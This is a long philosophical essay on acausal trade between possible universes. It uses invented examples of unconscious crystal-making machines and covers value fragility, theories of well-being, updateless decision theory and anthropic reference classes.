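People can't serve even a suitable goal unless they can work out what it is. Oesterheld suggests two ways to do this. One is to study humans, especially those already inclined to cooperate acausally, as a small sample. The other is to study the processes that produce values. On conventional views of physics, almost every agent in the multiverse either evolved or descends from something that did, so what biologists know about evolution is some guide to what those agents want.

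He recommends combining the two by starting with a human value and asking whether evolution would favour it in most places or whether it is an accident of human history. Extraterrestrials will surely care less than humans about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care about the wishes of others who can return a favour.

Oesterheld expects people to be more likely to take up acausal cooperation if they are open-minded and philosophical, think of goals as utility functions, or hold values that are unpopular in their own civilisation. Some civilisations will destroy themselves or never leave their planet, and he would give their values less weight.

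Only values about distant things matter for acausal trade. The best evidence Oesterheld finds about such values is a 2013 study in which the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as legal marijuana or less climate change. Participants supported a policy if they thought it would make people more caring and moral. Its expected effects on crime, poverty or technology mattered less, or not at all. If other species think about distant places in this way, they might want kindness among strangers more than wealth, but Oesterheld treats the result as tentative.

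A method that takes more computation is to simulate other histories. According to *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a civilisation that wanted to trade would simulate worlds like ours at the stage just before anyone can make lasting deals. It could then see who ends up in power, what they value and whether they want to trade.

Commenters on the post disagree about whether this would work. One objection is that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so traders would have to rely on samples. This would reward free-riders, who receive what others give to civilisations of their type and give nothing themselves. The reply is that if each civilisation simulates a million others, then on average a million others simulate it, and each can reward only those it sees rewarding others. That works if the simulations show particular civilisations that really exist,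 but if they show only what is typical of a type, a free-rider can still receive rewards meant for more generous civilisations of that type.

### Fragile values and populated regions

Even a good estimate of a partner's values might not be good enough. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that human value has many parts, and that a future missing just one of certain parts would be almost worthless. In his main example, a mind that has nearly every human value but doesn't get bored might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. Similarly, machines that had learned almost everything about why people like forests, but not that people get bored, might plant the same ideal grove on a billion planets.

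Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile, but thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates how fragile they are. A world of repetitive happiness may be boring, but it is much better than a world of suffering. Yudkowsky was also worried about machines that don't aim to serve human values, whereas a cooperator aims to serve its partners' values and lacks only information about them. Most importantly, a cooperator only needs to benefit many other cooperators, and it doesn't matter which ones.

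How hard that is depends on how values are distributed. Oesterheld illustrates this with two imaginary maps of possible values. On one, agents' actual values form small clusters separated by empty space, so acting on a slightly wrong guess about a civilisation's values satisfies nobody. On the other, they fill a compact region, so a wrong guess about one civilisation's values will match another's.

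The monarchs' production rates can be used to quantify this, although the calculation is not his. Suppose first that one queen and one king each have to guess what the other wants, and that a wrong guess produces nothing of value. Even if their decisions are perfectly correlated, each has to guess right more than a third of the time for cooperation to benefit them.

Suppose a vast number of rulers all decide alike and want a thousand different goods, with equal numbers wanting each. Each ruler can make 100 units of her own good or 300 units of another good that she guesses somebody wants. If every guess is right and the guesses are spread evenly across the thousand goods, cooperation triples the output of each good, although no ruler knows whom she is supplying. If only half of the guesses are right, the output of wanted goods still rises by half. The rulers gain as long as more than a third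 of their guesses are right. This holds whether they want a thousand goods or a million, so great variety need not prevent trade.

Oesterheld's example of a value system that no one holds is paperclip maximisation. If no one values crystals either, people who made them in the hope of pleasing someone would probably be wasting their effort.

Once people knew the right kind of crystal, though, the machines would be very easy to please, because people could make the same crystal for ever and the machines would never get bored. Yudkowsky thinks the vast majority of possible goal-maximisers similarly explore for a while and then repeat the best option they have found. The values of such machines may be harder to guess than those of humans but easier to satisfy.

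A commenter in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* suggests looking for agents that have a precise ideal but would settle for much less. Such agents might ideally want exact molecular shapes but accept a lot of granite spheres in trade. This wouldn't help with a machine that values only perfect crystals.

### Agents that feel neither pleasure nor pain

These methods might seem to fail for agents without feelings. The safest guess about a stranger is that it would rather be happy than in pain, but this guess is useless with the crystal-makers, who feel neither. Imagining how one would feel in their place doesn't help either.

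But natural selection acts on what creatures do. If the engineers evolved, they will avoid injury, look for food and probably return favours, because creatures that did otherwise left fewer descendants. Oesterheld describes preferences as tools for increasing an organism's fitness, and one can often work out what a tool is for without knowing whether using it feels like anything. He doesn't discuss a species of zombies, but his method seems to imply that it would be exactly as predictable as its conscious twin.

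Designed machines are harder to predict. Oesterheld expects many long-lasting civilisations to build artificial superintelligences, and warns that the machines' values may differ from their makers' because goals could be difficult to program correctly. A conscious machine with a misprogrammed goal would be just as hard to predict. If unconscious agents are less predictable on average, it will probably be because more of them are machines.

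The crystal-makers would have a harder time with people's values. Some of Oesterheld's critics argue that distant values are so uncertain that we should serve only our own. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. Anyone on Earth can see other value systems about as widespread as their own, so they have no reason to assume that theirs prevails elsewhere. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* goes further and says that a person's own values are one sample among countless others and should affect their actions very little.

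Oesterheld admits that his reply would be weaker on a planet where everyone shared the same values, because its inhabitants would have good reason to give little weight to any other particular value system. The crystal-makers live on such a planet. If they have never come across a goal other than making crystals, even in records of earlier inhabitants, they have little reason to plant forests for anyone.

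Neither side has to decide at once. Oesterheld recommends work that would benefit distant values whatever they turn out to be, such as making sure better-informed successors will cooperate. The machines could likewise set some matter aside until they knew more.

### Unusual agents

*Acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong's series that introduced the model of agents in separate rooms, argues that an agent may also be so rare that nobody would think of serving it. Distant agents have at best a statistical picture of how often life arises and what it is like, and an unusual agent can't tell them that it exists. Its own existence may be evidence that its type is more common than one would have thought, but only agents of the same type have that evidence, so only they are likely to trade much with it.

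Unusual agents also have less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines a large population of humans who share a utility function and appoint one person to decide what to do with everything. By coincidence, her way of making decisions has no connection with anyone else's. Distant agents don't know this, so they will treat humanity the same way whatever she does, and it may be rational for her to refuse to cooperate. The population can't plan to exploit this, because her appointment would then no longer be unlikely. If every agent were unusual enough, and their goals different enough, Armstrong thinks there might be no acausal trade.

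On this argument, an unconscious civilisation could expect very little from acausal trade if almost all other civilisations were conscious. But unconscious civilisations may not be rare. Oesterheld thinks it possible that most acausal cooperators are artificial intelligences or computer emulations of brains. If most of those are not conscious, conscious traders may be a minority.

Doubt about whether a partner exists reduces trade twice, which Armstrong calls a "double decrease". Suppose two agents can each help the other, but each additional unit of help takes more from the giver, so that giving *x* units of benefit takes *x*²/2 units from the giver. If both certainly exist and decide alike, each does best to give 1 unit. Each then loses half a unit and receives one, for a net gain of half a unit.

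Now suppose each agent thinks that the other exists with probability *q*. Each gives help only until its loss from giving one more unit reaches *q*, so it gives *q* units and loses *q*²/2. It has a probability *q* of receiving *q* units in return, so its expected return is *q*² and its expected net gain is *q*²/2. Compared with agents who are certain of each other, the two gain a quarter as much if *q* is one half, and a hundredth as much if *q* is one tenth. If we assume that a wrong guess about the other's values is worthless, the same formula covers doubt about values. Agents who are 50% sure of each other's existence, and have a one in five chance of guessing what the other wants, are in the same position as agents for whom *q* is one tenth.

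A very large number of possible partners could make up for this. A million possible partners who each have a 0.1% chance of existing offer the same total gain as one certain partner, provided that helping one doesn't increase the resources needed to help the next. The uncertainty still greatly reduces the total gain. On average, a thousand of the million will exist, and a thousand certain partners would offer a thousand times as much.

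### Partners who do not exist

The wiki entry *Acausal trade* allows that the parties may have no direct evidence of each other's existence, so some traders will be dealing with nobody. If someone ran every program that could be written in some simple language, instead of a few chosen because they cooperate, a small number might form real trading networks. Far more might contain some mistake about what else exists and spend their resources on partners who don't exist. An agent would find it hard to know which group it belonged to.

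One participant in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* calls it "nonstandard" to satisfy something nonexistent for the sake of a nonexistent reward. Another argues that there are more possible agents than the number of atoms in the universe multiplied by the number of femtoseconds in its history (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so using even one atom for one femtosecond to model any particular agent would give it far too much attention.

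This critic says a trader could at best serve an average of everyone's preferences. If preferences vary freely, that average wouldn't justify moving a single atom, and if they don't vary at all, her partners already want what she wants. Trade would make sense only if there were between about 10 and 10³⁰ plausible sets of preferences, which the critic considers an extraordinarily specific requirement.

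Others reply that traders don't need certainty or a model of the whole multiverse, only suitable partners. They can ignore agents whose goals are impossible under our physics, and agents who could never work out that people exist. The critic answers that finding the partners is the difficult part, because traders have to average over all the candidates to make an honest estimate.

The critic counts possible agents, but evolution and engineering presumably produce some kinds far more often than others. In the example with many rulers, even enormous variety did no harm as long as somebody wanted what each ruler made. Gifts to partners who don't exist are wasted, just like goods that nobody wants. If more than two thirds of the rulers' gifts were wasted for either reason, they would all have done better to make their own goods. Nobody knows what proportion real traders would waste.

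In an infinite multiverse, there may be no definite share of universes that contain a given kind of partner, and there is no agreed way to measure one. Several participants in the discussion would give more weight to universes that resemble our own. Trade would then mostly be with close neighbours, such as other branches of a quantum multiverse that share our early history.

In that case, the unconscious partners easiest for people to identify would be machines built by civilisations like ours. One participant recommends trading with agents like our own hypothetical AI descendants, because an agent's source code is much easier to work out if one wrote its ancestor's. But a universe with such machines had native observers at least until the machines were built. If no conscious being was ever involved in making the crystal-makers, people would have much less evidence about them.

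## A universe that pays in conscious lives

People may know exactly which crystals the machines want and still have no reason to make them. The machines can plant forests and build cathedrals in return, but nothing in their universe will ever enjoy them. Whether people would gain from the trade depends on what they value.

### What an unseen forest is worth

Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being, meaning what is ultimately good for a person, into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. A hedonist thinks that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, so she gains nothing from an unseen forest. The machines have even less to offer someone who cares only about reducing suffering, because a universe without experience contains no suffering. They can avoid making their universe worse by her standards, but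 they can't improve it.

Under a desire theory, what matters is that people get what they want, and some people want there to be forests. It is less clear that a forest in another universe makes them better off. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* attributes to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick the "experience requirement" that nothing improves a person's life unless it enters their experience. Critics reply that people also want things other than states of consciousness, such as a good reputation among strangers, and that getting these things seems to improve their lives. The trade doesn't depend on who is right, because a person could agree that the forest does nothing for her and still prefer that it exist.

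Objective list theories count some things as good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* gives success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health as classic examples. The unconscious engineers build bridges successfully, know how deep the river is and keep themselves in good repair. If nothing on the list requires experience, then, strangely, they already live fairly well and could fulfil their side of a trade with people by making more engineers.

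Most people who like such lists would presumably add that somebody conscious has to be living the life. They can do so without becoming hedonists by appealing to what the philosopher G. E. Moore called organic unities, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) explains that pleasure might be necessary for anything to have value, while knowledge or love adds more value once pleasure is present. A trading partner who held this view would see little value in a planet of blissful beings who knew nothing and loved nobody.

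### Moore's two worlds

The remaining possibility is that a forest has value even though it is good for nobody. Sidgwick denied this in *Methods of Ethics*. He could find nothing good apart from "some consciousness or feeling", and claimed that no one would think it rational to produce natural beauty that nobody could contemplate. He also held that physical processes, considered only as complicated movements of particles, are neither good nor bad. He was writing about the human body, but on his view the same would be true of everything the machines have built.

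Moore replied in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asks the reader to imagine the most beautiful world possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either or ever can. Moore thinks it is still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing better. He admits that it would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. But if beauty adds any value without them, Sidgwick's principle is false.

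Moore thought it highly improbable that anyone would face such a choice. Acausal trade would come close to offering it, because people's decision about crystals might determine whether an unreachable planet had forests or slag heaps. But the trade would use resources that could help conscious beings, and Moore held that in practice the pursuit of beauty for its own sake must give way to greater goods. In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, he calls the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1912 he held that every intrinsic good involves some state of consciousness.

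Even if each unseen forest had little value, the total might be large, because the machines have a whole universe to work with. If an unseen forest were worth a ten-thousandth of a forest with visitors, a million unseen forests would be worth a hundred visited ones. Someone who thinks no number of unseen forests could outweigh one visited forest would reject this calculation.

Moore's example may also fail to test whether unseen beauty has value. To compare the two worlds, the reader has to picture them, and may prefer the beautiful one because it is pleasanter to picture. Sidgwick offers a related explanation of why people seem to care about beauty itself. He argues that an artist can devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them, even though they are worth making only because somebody might. But Sidgwick also relies on intuition, and on a survey of what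 people ordinarily judge to be good, so neither philosopher can refute the other. Some environmental ethicists now hold a view like Moore's early one.

Knowledge is a harder case for Sidgwick. A man may prefer a painful truth to a comfortable fiction, and Sidgwick accepts that what he prefers is a relation between his mind and the facts rather than a state of consciousness. If the supposed truth turned out to be false, the man would think he had chosen wrongly. Sidgwick still denies that such relations are ultimately good apart from the consciousness that goes with them. He also thinks that bare cognition, without feeling or any relation to the truth, is neither desirable nor undesirable, so he would value a universe of Vulcans no more than a universe of forests.

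The machines need to know whether people would agree with Moore or Sidgwick about goodness after thinking it over, but not which of them was right. Oesterheld asks how far cooperators should idealise their partners' preferences, for example by correcting for cognitive biases. If the wish for unseen forests is a confusion, a partner that idealised people's preferences would not plant any.

| What the person on Earth values | A forest nobody sees | Conscious beings |
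|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Worthless | Valuable if they are happy |
| Less suffering, and nothing else | Worthless | Worthless at best, harmful if they suffer |
| Love and knowledge in conscious lives | Worthless | Valuable if their lives contain these |
| The existence of forests | Valuable | Worthless in themselves |
| Beauty, on Moore's view in 1903 | Slightly valuable | Much more valuable if they enjoy beauty |

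### Making the observers

Someone who values only experience can gain from the machines only if the machines make conscious beings. This is consistent with the premise that their universe has no conscious observers, because the premise excludes only native observers, and the machines could still make others.

The machines don't have to value the beings they make. Similarly, the suffering reducer in Oesterheld's example could create a society of happy people as a favour, even though doing so wouldn't advance her own goal.

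They could also offer simulations in return. A commenter in the forum discussion *Acausal trade confuses me. Is the following right?* says that an agent is just a program, so giving it something in return may just mean running it. Whether a hedonist should accept this trade depends on whether the simulated people feel anything.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give up 50 happy lives to make crystals and the machines make 200 beings in return. Assume that the machines cooperate if and only if people do. Let *p* now be the probability that the 200 beings are conscious, and assume that they are happy if they are conscious. People give up 50 lives for an expected 200*p* happy lives, so they gain only if *p* is greater than 0.25. If people's cooperation made the machines' cooperation only 50 percentage points more likely, the expected return would fall to 100*p*, and *p* would have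 to exceed 0.5.

Some of the beings might also be conscious but unhappy. If 20 of the 200 were miserable, and one miserable life cancelled one happy one, the payment would be worth 160 happy lives and *p* would have to exceed about 0.31. Moore thought that pain is a much greater evil than pleasure is a good. If a miserable life counted twice as much as a happy one, the threshold would be about 0.36.

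The exchange is risky even when the expected return is favourable. If the 200 beings share a design, probably either all of them are conscious or none are. At *p* = 0.3, people give up 50 lives for an expected 60, but there is a 70% chance that they get none. Trading with many civilisations would reduce this risk if each used a different design and their failures were independent. It wouldn't help if the doubt was about whether any machine could be conscious, because then either all the trades would produce conscious beings or none would.

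Some people who care about conscious beings want those who exist to be happy but are indifferent to creating more happy people. They would not want this trade, because the machines' universe has nobody in it to help and could only offer newly created lives.

### Can a builder without experience make it?

Machines that have never had an experience seem poorly equipped to find out what produces one, because they could inspect every part of themselves without finding an example. A person knows of at least one conscious system, herself. She can notice which changes to her brain affect what she feels, and compare her observations with those of people whose brains are similar.

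The zombie-like engineers might be even worse off, because their evidence is misleading. If they talk as people do, they report having experiences, and their scientists could develop the same theories of consciousness as ours. They would then conclude that beings like themselves are conscious, and would try to fulfill their side of the trade by creating more zombies.

But the machines could copy something they didn't understand. If they had worked out what people are like in enough detail, they could build a human body atom by atom. If their universe had the same physical laws as ours, people would have good reason to expect this copy to be conscious. If the laws were different, the machines might have to use simulations instead, and philosophers disagree about whether those would feel anything. Some think consciousness depends only on how a system is organised, while others think it requires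 living tissue.

The laws of the machines' universe might also make experience impossible. If intelligent machinery has existed there for a very long time and nothing has ever felt anything, that is some evidence that the laws do rule it out. All else equal, people should therefore set *p* lower for such a universe than for one with native observers.

A conscious builder would have an advantage because it could create conscious beings by making more of its own kind. With an unfamiliar design, it would be little better off than the machines, because its own experience wouldn't tell it whether a very different system was conscious. Neither builder could find out by asking the new beings, since a zombie would give the same answers as a conscious being. A conscious builder that knew what pain was like might take more care to avoid causing it, but that would depend on its values too.

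An unconscious builder can also be careful about whether the beings it makes are conscious, if its policy is to serve its partners' values and not just to appear to keep its side of the trade. Suppose that with the same resources it could make 200 beings of a design with a 20% chance of being conscious, or 100 of a design with a 70% chance. The first option gives an expected 40 conscious lives and the second gives 70. The builder can do this calculation without having any experiences of its own.

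### Letting each universe make what it makes best

The forum post *Universes can specialize* proposes more generally that each universe should produce the goods in which it has a comparative advantage, meaning those it can make while giving up relatively little of everything else. Universes with different physics, many of them not made of atoms, could differ enormously in what they make well. Each civilisation would simulate others to find out what acausal cooperators want, then fill its own universe with whatever it was best placed to supply. It could earn credit from some partners and use it to get goods from others. If people mostly get acausal trade right, the author expects our universe to consist largely of the good it is best placed to supply, which the post calls "diamonds".

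On this view, crystals might fill our universe while conscious lives filled the machines'. Both sides could gain even if people were better than the machines at making both lives and crystals. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that a ton of matter makes 10 happy lives or 100 crystals in our universe, and 5 lives or 10 crystals in theirs. If each side has one ton and makes only what it values, the result is 10 lives and 10 crystals. If the machines instead spend their whole ton on lives, and people spend 0.4 tons on crystals and the rest on lives, the result is 11 lives and 40 crystals.

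Doubt about consciousness has the same effect as lower productivity. The machines' ton is worth only 5*p* lives to people, who have to give up one life to replace the 10 crystals that the machines forgo. So both sides can gain from trade only if 5*p* is greater than 1, which means *p* must be greater than 0.2.

The author admits that the market picture isn't quite right, since comparative advantage may not matter if everyone maximises one compromise utility function. In offhand comments quoted in the post, DiGiovanni says that people working on acausal trade already treated specialisation as roughly the baseline policy. Emery Cooper, a researcher also quoted there, expects compromise goods to be important too, because many values concern groups of complex minds and are partly compatible. Machines that built one happy civilisation with forests, friendships and science could satisfy hedonism,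 objective list theory and Moore's 1903 views at once.

The post also suggests a limit on what the machines could demand in return. In its example, Alice badly wants one specific QR code somewhere in another universe. No inhabitant of that universe can demand much for making it, because others there would compete to make it for less. The same would apply if somebody badly wanted a single conscious being in an otherwise unconscious universe, provided that universe contained several independent traders.

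### Why care about goods elsewhere?

A commenter on *Universes can specialize* objects that the division of labour depends on moving goods to the people who want them, and doesn't see how anyone benefits from goods that can never arrive. The author agrees that the argument depends on people caring about what exists in other universes, but does care about this and expects that many others do too.

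The objection has a better answer when the goods are conscious lives, because the beings who enjoy those lives benefit where they are and nothing has to be delivered. A mother whose daughter has emigrated can want her to be happy without expecting to receive any of that happiness herself. The objection is stronger against forests, because an unseen forest benefits nobody in either universe. Someone who wants the forest has to say, with Moore, that its existence is good anyway, or simply that she prefers it.

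Another commenter asks how anyone knows that these universes exist, and would not find long chains of reasoning about things nobody can ever encounter very satisfying. The author doesn't argue the point and says that readers can treat the whole post as conditional on acausal cooperation working. That is fair for an argument about what would follow if it did work, but someone deciding whether to give up 50 lives would need an answer to the commenter's question.

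A third worry is that most minds may converge on similar values, which would make trade pointless, as the author also notes. The commenter who raises it suggests that universes are most likely to differ in how many sapient species evolved independently in them. If "sapient" includes being conscious, a universe without native observers has no such species, and its machines can't raise the number by building people, because those people would not have evolved independently. Someone who valued native life for its own sake could therefore reject even an offer of billions of happy lives.

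Another objection is that societies that sacrifice reward at home for other universes will be rare. The commenter who raises it assumes that societies with more total reward are more likely to exist. This is plausible for societies that compete with their neighbours, as it was for the moss, but a civilisation without rivals could give away part of its wealth and still survive.

### Experience inside the predictions

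*Universes can specialize* predicts that civilisations will simulate many others, even if they cooperate through correlation rather than prediction. If a simulation of people is detailed enough to be conscious, the machines' universe could contain conscious observers before any trade takes place. Some of them would probably suffer. Human history includes famines and wars, and machines that wanted accurate predictions would have no reason of their own to leave these out.

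One heading in Oesterheld's appendix is "If being in a simulation is bad, avoid creating one". Machines without feelings would have to follow this advice for their partners' sake, which is also why they would plant forests.

This suffering could make the exchange a bad one. In the example of 200 beings for 50 lives, suppose the machines' predictions contain enough suffering to cancel 100 happy lives. If the 200 beings are simulations of the same kind, either both groups are conscious or neither is. People then expect 100*p* lives instead of 200*p*, so *p* has to exceed 0.5 for them to gain. If the suffering cancels 150 lives or more, they can't gain even if the beings are certain to be conscious. They would do better if the machines predicted them with software that felt nothing and created conscious biological beings in return.

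Under EDT, this suffering counts against trading only to the extent that people should expect more of it if they choose to trade. Some of it might occur whatever people decide, because the machines could simulate them out of scientific interest or to find out whether they are worth trading with.

People could predict the machines at less risk, because a faithful simulation of a universe without experience should contain no experience either, at least until the simulated machines start making conscious beings. People could stop the simulation once it showed what the machines had decided.

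Because proofs or rough models would avoid this suffering, the person who cares only about suffering has a reason to trade after all. She might make crystals if the machines used a harmless method. But if they planned to run painful simulations only so that she would make crystals to stop them, doing so would reward a threat. *Universes can specialize* says cooperators should coordinate to discourage coercion. She could follow that advice by compensating the machines for the extra computation a harmless method needs, while refusing to make crystals to end suffering they would cause only to get crystals from her.

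## An agreement made before knowing which universe one is in

The trades so far assume that both partners exist, even if neither can be sure of it. But perhaps there is only one universe, and its laws determine whether its inhabitants are people or crystal-making machines. If they are people, there are no machines to plant forests for them, so making crystals seems pointless. Some decision theorists would say that it could still be rational, based on a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging.

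### Paying after the coin has landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes Omega, a completely honest being that can predict what people will do. Omega tells a woman that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted she would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for the $100. Nothing else depends on her answer, and she will never meet Omega again.

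Most people would keep the $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), compared with nothing for refusing. A player would have done well to commit to paying then, but she only hears about the game after the coin has landed. Nesov adds that the coin may be deterministic, so that practically nobody in any branch of reality ever gets the $10,000.

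EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't recommend paying Omega here. According to the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay when asked, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. The evidential agent accepts that paying would be good evidence about what she would have received on heads, but she refuses because she knows the coin landed tails.

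*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to a card game in which Alice does better if her opponent thinks her card is low. She is tempted to show a low card, but if she always does, her opponent will know that any card she hides is high. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low cards too, and lose a little whenever she has one.

### Choosing a policy

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), is meant to handle such cases. His agent has source code S and must choose an output after receiving X, a string of bits that represents all its memories and sense data. It treats each possible universe as a program that may run S. For each possible output, it works out what would happen in all the programs it cares about if S gave that output on receiving X, and it chooses the output with the best average result. It never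 sets the probability of a universe to zero because of what it has seen. In the mugging, the program for heads contains Omega's prediction of what S does on tails, so the agent's answer on tails affects both branches, and the agent pays.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version that makes all its choices at once. Before receiving any input, the agent considers every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and computes its expected utility:

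EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*)

The sum runs over possible histories *E*. U(*E*) is how good *E* is, and M(*f*, *E*) is how probable *E* is if the agent follows the mapping *f*. The agent finds the mapping that gives the largest sum, and then only has to look up its answer in that mapping.

An updateless agent can still learn from what it sees. In one of Dai's examples, it has to give the probability that the next ball from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. If the first ball is red, it gives four ninths for the second, as an ordinary reasoner would, because the best policy is one that responds to the balls already drawn. Its choices differ from an updating agent's only when what it does in one situation affects the outcome in another. *Anthropic decision theory* applies the same idea to agents who don't know which of several copies they are, and presents its approach as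 a version of updateless decision theory.

### Consciousness as the coin

Omega's coin can be replaced with a chance event that determines whether the inhabitants of the universe are conscious. The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the papers discussed here. With a probability of one half, only universe A exists, and its inhabitants are conscious people. Otherwise, only universe B exists, and its inhabitants are unconscious machines. Under the policy, whoever exists does something to promote the values of those who might have existed instead. Measured by people's values, the policy loses 1 unit if A exists, because people use resources on crystals, which the machines value. It gains 3 units if B exists, because the machines plant forests, which people value.

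| What exists | Value of the policy by people's standards |
|---|---|
| Only A | −1 |
| Only B | +3 |
| Both | +2 |

Before any evidence, the policy has an expected value of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = +1. A person in A who takes her own experience as proof that B does not exist is in the same position as the woman whose coin landed tails, and she values the policy at −1.

The forests in B would be even stranger things to value than the unseen forests discussed earlier, because the people who wanted them would never have lived. To count them as worth 3, a person has to care about a reality that never contained her. This is unusual but not absurd. Someone choosing which of two planets her descendants will settle might care about the forests on each, even if the choice also determined whether she was ever born.

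If both universes exist, the disagreement disappears. She learns from her experience only that she is in A. The forests in B still exist, so the policy is worth +2 both before and after she considers that experience. She still needs a reason to think that the machines' choice is correlated with hers, as she did in every earlier case.

She may be unsure which of these cases holds. Let *b* be the prior probability that both universes exist, with the rest divided equally between A alone and B alone. Before any evidence, the policy is worth 1 + *b*, which is always positive. Once she learns that A exists, the probability that B also exists becomes 2*b*/(1 + *b*). Giving up 1 unit for a possible 3 is worthwhile only if this probability is greater than one third, which requires *b* to be greater than one fifth. Someone who thinks a multiverse fairly likely can therefore accept the policy without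 being updateless. Dai suggests that an agent should by default allow for Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure physically exists. If that idea is true, A and B both exist, provided that a mathematical structure can describe each of them.

### Would a zombie reach the same conclusion?

A person doesn't need her consciousness as evidence that she isn't a crystal-maker, because she remembers going to school and no crystal-maker has memories like that. She would need it only if the inhabitants of B were zombies whose memories and sense data matched people's exactly.

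A zombie in B would also announce that she was obviously conscious, and would wrongly conclude that B did not exist. If the person refuses to make crystals on these grounds, the zombie likewise refuses to plant forests, and their shared policy is worth 0 instead of +1. The person can reply that her evidence is her experience, which the zombie lacks, rather than her announcement. She may be right, but she still can't use that evidence to do anything the zombie wouldn't do. Dai's agent would receive the same X in both universes and would have to give the same answer, so for an updateless agent it doesn't matter whether experience counts as evidence.

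An agent who updates values the policy at −1 if her experience rules out B, and at +1 if she thinks she is as likely to be the zombie as the person. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give the second attitude some support in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They suggest that whether an agent should think it might be a certain entity perhaps ought to depend only on that entity's behaviour or functional properties. They are writing about a predictor's model of the agent, not zombies, but a zombie twin would meet this criterion because it acts exactly as the person does.

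Many people will find this hard to accept, because a woman with toothache seems to have no reason to wonder whether she has never felt anything. But she can remain certain that she feels pain and still see that a rule of acting on that certainty would not promote her values.

### Counting observers

Bostrom and others have proposed general rules for reasoning about one's place in the world. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as if she were a random member of her reference class, the set of observers she might have been. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also treat her own existence as evidence that many such observers exist.

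The two rules give different answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem. A sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first waking. When she wakes, self-sampling alone gives heads a probability of one half. Adding self-indication gives one third, because tails produces more wakings. Neal (2006) discusses an awkward consequence of self-indication in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. A "presumptuous philosopher" considers a theory on which there are ten trillion intelligent species a trillion times more likely than one on which there are ten, before looking at any experiment that could distinguish them.

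Neal's formulas depend on how many observers have exactly the same evidence as the person reasoning. Self-sampling divides this number by the size of the reference class, and adding self-indication cancels the division. If only conscious beings count as observers, a universe without them adds nothing to the number, so the person gives no weight to being in it. Neal doesn't discuss such universes, but this follows from the formulas.

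An agent can be certain that she is not in a particular universe and still care about the goods that exist there, just as she can care what grows on an uninhabited island. She can conclude from observer counts that she does not live in B. Whether B exists as well as A is a separate question, and the answer can depend on who belongs in the reference class.

Suppose she thinks it equally likely that A exists alone and that both exist. A has 10 billion people and B has 30 billion unconscious inhabitants. The table gives the probability she should assign to B's existence given her own evidence.

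| Who is in the reference class | Self-sampling alone | With self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious beings only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Machines too, though she knows she isn't one | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Zombies too, and she can't tell whether she is one | 1/2 | 4/5 |

In the second row, self-sampling lowers the probability of B to one fifth, because the agent would be less likely to find herself a person if three quarters of observers were machines. This is below the threshold of one third, so an agent who updates would refuse to make crystals. If she leaves the machines out of the reference class, they become more probable as partners. In the last row, each person is assumed to have three zombie counterparts in B, so if B exists, four beings have her evidence instead of one.

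### Leaving zombies out

In *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, Schneider and Olum (2013) define an observer as any conscious agent. They argue that a person's reference class must include at least every observer with the same memories, thoughts and experiences as her, since she could be any of them. In a footnote, they compare excluding such an observer to calling it a zombie, since nobody has to consider that she might be a zombie. So every argument against the possibility of zombies is also an argument against excluding any of these observers.

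Schneider and Olum think a faithful computer simulation of a person should count. But then a second computer that only copies each state of the first seems to count as well, and so does a magnetic tape of the states, and perhaps even the sequence of numbers considered as pure mathematics. They find this ridiculous but can see no clear place to draw the line. They are also troubled that questions about minds, which traditionally had no practical effect, now influence which theories of cosmology people should believe.

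*An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) recommends including every form of consciousness in the reference class, because a narrower class would have arbitrary limits. It then argues that superintelligent AI is unlikely to become widespread, because if it did, human minds would be improbably poor examples of consciousness. The argument doesn't apply to unconscious superintelligences, since they aren't in the class. Someone who accepts it could therefore expect very few conscious machines in the multiverse but any number of unconscious trading partners.

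Restricting the reference class to conscious beings has a worse consequence for ordinary life. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that one could then test the hypothesis that other people exist but feel nothing. If about 10¹¹ humans have lived, the chance of being a particular one of them was 1 in 10¹¹ if all were conscious, but 1 if only that person was. Self-sampling alone therefore favours the hypothesis that everyone else feels nothing by a factor of 10¹¹. Self-indication cancels this factor but leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem.

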